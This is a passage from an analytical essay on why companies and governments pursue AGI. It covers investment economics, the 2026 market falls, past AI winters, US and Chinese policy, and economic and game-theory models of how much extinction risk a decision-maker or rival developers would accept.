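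AI would have to earn about $2.4 trillion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff, to justify the planned investment. Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of GDP than the railway or electrification booms took. A 10% annual return on that would be about $1 trillion. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data-centre campus, and if it lasts five years, replacing it would take another $1.4 trillion a year. The $2.4 trillion total is more than twenty times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

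It is also only about 2.4% of a world economy of $100 trillion. AI that raised world output by 5% could pay for this if its sellers captured half of the gain. The AI would have to be much more useful and much more widely adopted than it is now, but it wouldn't have to do everything people do. So investors could give up on AGI and still have a reason to finance most of the same data centres, which developers could use for AGI research.

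A single developer has to keep improving its models to keep its customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to rivals. If every developer stopped at the same level, customers would have nowhere better to go, and each company could save the cost of training new models. Share prices would still fall, because they include expected growth that might never come. But today's revenue would be much safer if every company halted than if one halted alone.

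### The market falls of late 2026

AI shares dipped in September, after AI executives called for a slowdown, and fell much further in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% in a day, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending, what it would earn and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another fall on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 close.

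Anthropic went public in the middle of this. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes hopes that the listing would revive the sector. The shares reached $115 on the Nasdaq, then dropped below $76 on November 24, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokerages stayed positive.

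None of this took money from Anthropic, which keeps what it raised whatever happens to its share price. Two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day in this period, investors had paid more per share than the $70 to $78 the company first asked for. At $76 a share, they still valued it at nearly $1.4 trillion.

The falls had no clear effect on spending plans by early December. At the end of October the four big companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, compared with $720 billion to $745 billion in July. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount, according to Charles Fitzgerald. Those figures predate the November falls, and the companies will probably not revise them before their next results, early in 2027. Alphabet and Microsoft could also point to the strong growth they reported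 in cloud computing, which *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) links to demand for AI.

A longer slump would matter more than it would have two years ago, because the largest builders now spend more than their operations bring in. People disagree about how much it would hurt everyone else. Martin says that any commercially harmful decision by the AI companies would probably affect the whole American economy. In the model that Furman used, an end to both the building boom and the gains in AI shares takes about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is "nothing resembling a recession". He warns that this is only one model. It is also roughly symmetrical, so a modest boost from the boom implies a modest loss when it ends, and it may understate a crash in which hidden debts cause lenders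 to fail. If Furman's figures are about right, a government could let the AI companies shrink without wrecking the economy.

### The two AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and in his 1973 report he concluded that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised. He blamed a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods that solve toy problems fail on real ones. The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities. In the United States, Congress had already pressed the Defense Department to fund only research with a military use. DARPA, the department's research agency, cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition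 research at Carnegie Mellon University.

Companies and governments then returned with far more money, attracted by expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one to put together customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. By their account, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

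National rivalry helped bring government money into AI. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that reasoned by logic, and eventually spent about $400 million on it. Britain answered with the Alvey programme, worth £350 million including industry's share, and DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative over the following decade.

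Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain, and they made absurd mistakes in situations their rules didn't cover. Many ran on specialised computers, a market worth about half a billion dollars that collapsed in 1987 as cheaper ordinary machines caught up. DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals, and Japan offered the software free to anyone.

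Some researchers carried on through both AI winters. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when Lighthill's report came out, and he kept working on neural networks while most of the field thought them a dead end. From 2004 a Canadian research institute supported him and a small group of like-minded scientists with a few hundred thousand dollars a year. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI.

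The two AI winters delayed research without ending it, and very little money was needed to keep it going. Two cases are weak evidence, however, and the field's recovery depended on luck. Gamers had paid for the development of chips that happened to suit neural networks, and the internet had supplied the pictures to train them on. A technology without such help might not have recovered.

### If the money left now

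The earlier AI winters came when the technology failed to work. Investors could now lose money on technology that works, because they paid too much for it or because competition pushed prices down. Many telecommunications companies went bankrupt this way around 2000, but their fibre-optic cables supported the internet's later growth. Data centres would also survive a crash. Their chips would lose value faster than cable does, but the buildings and power connections would last, and whoever bought them cheaply could start again at a lower cost.

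Someone could probably keep pursuing AGI after a crash in investment. Google, Microsoft and Meta made large profits from search, software and advertising long before AI, and Google DeepMind could continue on a fraction of its present budget. Anthropic has its $240 billion, though it also has contracts to meet. OpenAI looks more exposed because its losses are widening and it has not yet held a share sale. A crash would therefore probably concentrate AGI research in the firms that least need outside money and in states that want AGI for reasons other than profit.

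Even the richest firms might be hurt, because partners such as Microsoft and Amazon would bear the losses if a developer failed to pay for the computing it had reserved. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new ways of financing data centres make such exposures harder to see and more likely to cause losses at the same time. A crash that hit all the large companies at once could delay frontier training for years, since the most capable models need the most compute.

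Less money might help some lines of research. François Chollet, an AI researcher, considers language models a detour on the way to AGI and has complained that they "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for every other idea. If he is right, a crash would send some talented people back to cheaper and more original work, as the first two AI winters did. A crash would slow progress much more if today's methods are the right ones.

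## What governments want from AGI

A government that took over AGI research after a crash would not need to profit from it. Governments have three main reasons to back advanced AI: economic growth, military advantage and keeping the technology from a rival. Officials tend to group these together as "leadership", but each is a different reason to hurry.

A country can buy or copy what another has invented, so it doesn't need to be first to get economic growth from AGI. Military advantage requires being ahead, since a weapon loses much of its value once the other side has it too. A government that only wants to keep AGI from a rival could be content if nobody built it.

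Policy documents show which aims a government is willing to declare. Budgets are a better guide to its priorities, but a government can badly want AI and still spend little on it if companies are already paying for its development.

### What Washington declares and what it funds

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. But it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It says the main bottleneck may be slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as health care. Much of the plan is ordinary industrial policy, such as faster building permits, a bigger electricity grid and training for electricians.

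The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and to have priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. It also wants spies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. To deny AI to adversaries, it proposes checking the location of advanced chips and restricting more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines. It wants American companies to sell chips, models and software to allies so that they don't turn to China.

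In a collection of expert reactions from the Atlantic Council, Trey Herr objected that if we don't know where the race is going, "it will be hard to say when we've won". The space race had a clear end point, a moon landing, but economic growth has none, and military advantage has one only if AI can give a country a permanent lead.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners approved the report. Their definition of AGI included surpassing "the sharpest human minds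 at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the abilities of an educated adult.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI, because everyone seemed to be heading that way. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter replied that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commission can only advise, and federal money has since gone mostly to other things.

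The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists some of the newest projects, which apply AI to particular scientific problems, such as simulating a fusion device, managing geothermal reservoirs and designing enzymes. There have been reports that the department is diverting some of the money from other research, but Darío Gil, who runs the programme, disputed them in his interview with Zhang.

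The Pentagon buys frontier AI. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined ceiling of $800 million is less than 5% of what Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts are far smaller than a Manhattan Project, but that doesn't show that Washington is indifferent to AGI. Investors are already paying to develop it, and the government can help them with land, permits and light regulation at little cost to its budget.

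American documents have also become harder to interpret, because in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change applies to websites, reports and policy documents but not to existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In December some agencies were still using the old term, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. So when the Department of Energy announces awards to advance "Super Intelligence", the term includes the geothermal software.

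### The chip export rules

The United States has acted most forcefully to keep advanced AI from rivals. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies bear most of the cost through lost sales, so the policy adds little to government spending.

Washington has not tried to keep every advanced chip from China, though. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that earlier rules had blocked, in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Opponents say the chips help China catch up now. Either way, if a government were convinced that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world, it would be unlikely to sell its rival chips for building it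 in return for a share of the revenue.

The rules have since tightened again. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in other countries. From November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Its report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule. In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

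Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this is only partial evidence that China can do without Nvidia's chips.

### What China declares and what it funds

China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" guidelines, sets targets for the use of AI but none for AGI. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published the guidelines in August 2025. They call for AI throughout science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The headline targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

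Chinese leaders have mentioned AGI, however. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. Beijing's city government adopted measures to promote it the following month. Translators render the Chinese phrase either as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", which could mean little more than a chatbot that handles many tasks.

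Some Chinese companies are much less ambiguous. DeepSeek has said from the start that it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba has its roadmap to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues trace the use of that roadmap in the American debate to the American Enterprise Institute. The think tank cites the roadmap and Alibaba's $53 billion of investment as proof that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But Alibaba announced that investment in February 2025, seven months before the roadmap, as a three-year budget for cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Much of it would make sense even if the company only wanted to rent out computers.

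In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but would still let foreigners use them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. A government that expected its models to decide the balance of power would probably want stricter controls, although officials could lengthen the list later.

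Europe's leaders worry more about depending on others who could deny them the technology. According to Xinhua, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told them in November 2026 that Europe plans seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", and needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly. A blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and focus on fields such as health, manufacturing and robotics. Europe could meet those goals without building AGI.

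| Spending | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission, committed by July 2026 | Over $5 billion |
| Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers | Up to $0.8 billion |
| China's national AI investment fund, set up in 2025 | About $8 billion |
| Europe's planned gigafactories | About €30 billion |
| Alibaba, over three years | $53 billion |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, expected in 2026 | $720–740 billion |

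The amounts cover different periods, and the last two include ordinary cloud computing. Still, in a single year the four American companies expect to spend over 140 times the Genesis commitment and about 40 times Alibaba's annual average. No government in the table is spending on AGI at close to the scale of private investment.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

Many American officials and executives think China is racing for AGI. They can point to the Politburo's statement, the ambitions of DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a 2017 national plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's best models are only months behind America's. A government with a secret AGI project would also be unlikely to describe it in the AI Plus guidelines.

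The case that China mainly wants wide use of AI rests on its official targets and on how little computing power it has assembled. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power.

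The seven per cent figure compares two data centres, so it doesn't measure the gap between the countries. Developers can train a model across several sites or rent computers abroad, as Chinese companies have done. The comparison is also better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. A country that was desperate for AGI but couldn't get the best chips would also have small data centres, and it might promote wide adoption because it could win that contest.

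The spending that China controls is better evidence of what its government wants. China has the electricity and money for a crash programme with inferior chips, but its national AI fund of about $8 billion is small for a state that believes its survival is at stake. The public evidence suggests that China's government wants strong AI industries and independence from American suppliers, while some of its companies want AGI. The American documents show something similar about the United States, though American companies have far more money and chips.

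Neither position is fixed. Much of what a country builds to spread AI, including data centres, chip factories and trained engineers, would also serve an AGI programme if its leaders changed their minds.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

That overlap makes it hard for either government to reassure the other. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, draws on the idea of a security dilemma. A country builds something for its own safety, its rival can't tell whether the purpose is defensive, and the rival builds more in response. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted to attack.

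The invented numbers from the first section show how this could happen with AGI. The actor there would stop if it was more than 60% confident that its rivals would stop too. Suppose both governments are like that, but each puts the chance of the other stopping at only 50%, so both continue. Each then takes the other's new data centres as confirmation and lowers its estimate to 30%, so the distrust that was mistaken at the start is now justified.

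Language can have the same effect. Officials in Beijing who read that the American government seeks "global dominance" and is funding "Super Intelligence" could reasonably conclude that it has begun a national race to superintelligence. They would need to know about Trump's order to realise that "Super Intelligence" may refer to geothermal software. Americans who read *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI can misread China's aims in the same way.

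In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise advocates of racing for treating the rival's choice as settled. They concede that the United States might be justified in racing if China were certain to race, but they argue that American racing makes China more likely to race. They did not think a race was under way in 2025. By their definition, a country is racing only if the main motive for its AI policy is to reach AGI before others.

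The original Manhattan Project shows that correcting such a mistake late may not stop a project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that the German project was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on. The United States was still fighting Japan, had already spent most of the money and was thinking about the Soviet Union.

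### What would weaken the national motive

Governments would have less reason to hurry if they doubted that AGI would bring lasting superiority. Advocates of racing expect AGI to bring what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one country to take control of all the others. They expect AGI to automate most labour, including research, and the resulting vast economic and technological lead to become a military one. Each of these steps takes time, during which rivals could improve their own AI. A nuclear-armed rival could also retaliate unless the leader found a way to disable its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing the race is much less frightening if the losers can catch up.

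The main counterargument is that recursive self-improvement could make even a small lead permanent. Evidence that self-improvement is slow, or that followers can quickly reproduce each advance, would therefore weaken the case for rushing more than general reassurances about China's intentions would.

How much a country gains from building AGI first also depends on what it would get by coming second. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the second country still benefits from using the AGI that the first has built, and the larger that benefit, the less there is to gain from coming first. Selling AI widely increases the benefit and export controls reduce it, so a policy meant to protect America's lead may make China more determined to build its own AGI.

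Leaders might also fear losing control at home. A government worried about mass unemployment, or about companies becoming more powerful than the state, can reduce those dangers by limiting AI within its own borders, whatever its rivals do. Fear of a global catastrophe, however, does little to slow a country whose rival could cause the same catastrophe.

China's leaders have accepted large commercial losses to keep control. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, days before it was due to become the largest in history. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". These measures controlled how companies used technology, and the state might take over an AGI project instead of ending it. American officials have been more relaxed. The White House plan describes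 the inner workings of frontier AI as "poorly understood", but treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other high-stakes work.

A very large lead could also remove the need to hurry. Roussel and colleagues find that a leading country that fears catastrophe may do best to pause, because it can delay and stay ahead. The country behind may keep racing if it sees a chance to overtake. A six-month pause would leave the United States in front if its lead were 12 months, but not if it were three.

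So far America's lead has not made its government more cautious. In 2025 the White House described the United States as the world leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models, but still called winning the race imperative. If the new chip rules delay Chinese developers as much as Moonshot expects, the lead will grow, and Washington could use the extra time for caution. But American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would keep racing each other unless the government imposed the same limit on all of them.

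## When the gains would justify the risk for a single decision-maker

Companies and governments that fear a rival have a reason to keep pursuing AGI even if they think it is too dangerous. But if a single well-informed decision-maker with no rivals, who wants what is best for everyone, would also go ahead, agreements between rivals might not end the pursuit, because the gains alone could keep it going.

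### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. He starts from the value Americans place on staying alive. A typical estimate for a year of life is $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. Running the AI for one more year gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of a year of life, which is worth 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, so the decision-maker continues. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the loss is 12% and the AI should never run.

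As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The decision-maker should stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the AI should run for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, the AI should run for only four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

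A one-off gamble on AI shows why a ceiling on utility matters. Suppose life at today's consumption is worth 6 units and death 0, and let c be consumption after AI as a multiple of today's. With logarithmic utility, life after AI is worth 6 + ln c. If marginal utility falls faster, as in a second example, life after AI is worth 7 − 1/c, which never exceeds 7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the value of life after AI is more than 6.

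| Consumption multiplied by | Value, logarithmic | Highest acceptable risk | Value, sharply diminishing | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 100 | 10.6 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |
| Infinity | Infinite | Anything below 100% | 7 | 14% |

The 28%, for example, is 1 − 6/8.3.

Jones's second model also treats AI as a single gamble, but the economy grows by 2% a year without it. That makes gambling less attractive, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. With sharply diminishing utility, it halves the limit for infinite consumption from 14% to 7%. Jones also considers what happens if AI halves death rates, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks of extinction that his decision-maker would accept:

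| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rates halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rates halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds it unappealing that strictly logarithmic utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He notes that much of economics assumes extra consumption loses value faster than logarithmic utility implies.

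In the two lower rows, longer lives matter much more than wealth. A person who dies of cancer loses the same thing as one who dies in an AI catastrophe, so fewer deaths from disease directly offset a higher risk from AI. Jones's decision-maker gives slightly less weight to later years, so a doubled lifespan is worth only about a third more than today's, but that is enough to justify about a one-in-four risk of catastrophe.

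The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5%. That is almost exactly Jones's limit for 10% growth alone in the middle row, and far below the 29% limit if AI also halves death rates. The case for taking a risk of that size therefore depends largely on medical progress, which narrower tools such as AlphaFold might also bring.

### The deaths that delay would cost

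In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the gains and risks of building superintelligence in years of life, counting only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now rather than never lengthens the average life whenever

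(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The gains would justify any risk below 97%. This limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom also uses, the limit falls to about 44%. If they don't discount it but AI adds only 20 years to their lives, the limit is 33%.

The decision-maker could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, but 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year saves, on average, about 2% of people from dying in a failed launch. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. The expected gain and loss from waiting are about equal, so it is about time to launch.

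If the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom's formula gives these answers:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. A short wait is enough if the research is very fast.

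The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay, though. It uses the same 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, because that fits an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the best delay in the 10% row would be about 20 years instead of nine. The best delay for people alive today is somewhere between the two, because their death rate would rise as they aged.

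Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly towards AGI, then being prepared to pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

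### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

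In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended his approach of counting only existing people. He does not endorse it as a complete view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments care little about people who might live in future millennia. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic seems right, and the distinction greatly affects the result.

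Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size. Extinction would then prevent 100,000 future years of life for each person alive today. On this assumption, launching now is better than never launching only if (1 − x) × 101,400 > 100,040, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 1.3%.

This assumes that AI does nothing for later generations. If it lengthened their lives too, the limit would rise again. In the most cautious row of Jones's table, giving the future more weight lowers the limit for infinite consumption from 2.6% to 0.9%, but the limit rises above 90% if AI also halves death rates. However, Jones's decision-maker must either develop AI now or never develop it. Someone who cares about the distant future loses little by waiting for AI to become safer, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for that reason.

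Neither Jones nor Bostrom allows for outcomes worse than death. A LessWrong commenter suggested that a few people could control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is at all likely, the acceptable risks are lower than their calculations imply.

### What a company can lose

A company can lose no more than its entire value. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares. If AGI would make a company of that size ten times as valuable, and the company counts only its own value, it should accept any risk of catastrophe below 90%.

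American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. If AGI were worth 20 times as much to the country as to the company, or $270 trillion, the country should still refuse any risk above about 7%. At risks between 7% and 90%, the company would go ahead even though the country would be better off if it stopped.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar gap from a model of two AGI developers. A planner who cares about both developers counts both of their losses from a catastrophe, so the planner requires a larger payoff before deploying AGI than a developer that counts only its own loss. This planner still ignores everyone who isn't a developer, so the real gap would be much wider.

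The people who run a company would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have more to lose than their shares. They are already rich, and in Jones's models rich people have the least reason to gamble for more consumption. But they might still gamble for prestige or a longer life. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that rivalry can make matters worse, because firms in a large enough market race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

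### What would make even this decision-maker wait

The decision-maker would have good reason to wait if safety research could reduce the risk quickly, but nobody knows whether it can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explores this question using the example of a developer whose AI can already do all software engineering. At full speed, the developer would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control.

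Gan's alternative is to put all the developer's computing power into safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can keep to that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep the monthly danger below Gan's limit of roughly 1% without delaying AI by more than a year.

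Waiting is also worth more if tests can reveal whether a system is dangerous. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a controlled trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Similarly, when Bostrom adds tests to his model, the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, rather than setting a launch date in advance.

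Medical progress without AGI would reduce the harm of waiting for it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most people alive today could still expect to benefit. A commenter on LessWrong complained that Bostrom treats such advances as a side case and never estimates how likely they are.

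The option to wait also changes Jones's results. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a pause to Jones's model, and with the code corrected in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases. But Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early to be useful, push the work into secret military programmes or become permanent.

The decision-maker could also pay for more safety research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Across Jones's simulations of many combinations of risk and effectiveness, the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP a year, without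 counting future generations. He told Gilson (2026), in a Stanford business school interview, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In about a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending could do little to reduce it. If the risk is negligible, the decision-maker can go ahead. If it is large and neither money nor time can reduce it, the decision-maker must either accept it or give up the technology.

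## How rivals keep each other going: game-theory models

A decision-maker without rivals can wait for safer AI and lose little but time. One with a rival may also lose the race by waiting, and the rival faces the same risk. Game theory studies choices like this, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. Several researchers have used it to work out when self-interested developers would stop, but they disagree about whether greater danger makes rivals more likely to do so.

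### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two identical countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or hastily. One of them is certain to build it first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, its benefit from using its rival's AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an equal chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance drops to x. Haste by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which covers the added danger of misuse, war and loss of control.

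Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. Two careful countries can expect 70 each. A country that hurries alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth an extra 12, so it gains by hurrying if c is below 12. In general, haste pays against a careful rival when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A country's expected payoffs look like this on either side of the threshold:

| Who hurries | Payoff if c = 5 | Payoff if c = 20 |
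| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country | 70 | 70 |
| This country alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both countries | 65 | 50 |
| The rival alone | 53 | 38 |

When c is 5, each country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, it becomes a coordination game. A country that hurries alone loses 8, so neither has a reason to abandon shared restraint. But a country whose rival hurries still does better by hurrying too, so two countries that start out hurrying will keep doing so.

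This last point holds however large c is, because both countries bear the cost once either hurries. But a greater danger can still restrain a country that is unsure what its rival will do. Under these payoffs, a country should be careful whenever the chance that its rival will be careful exceeds 12/c. That threshold falls from 60% when c is 20 to 20% when c is 60.

Governments could also lower the threshold from 12 to 6 by raising either the second country's benefit from 40 to 70 or a careful country's chance of winning from 30% to 40%.

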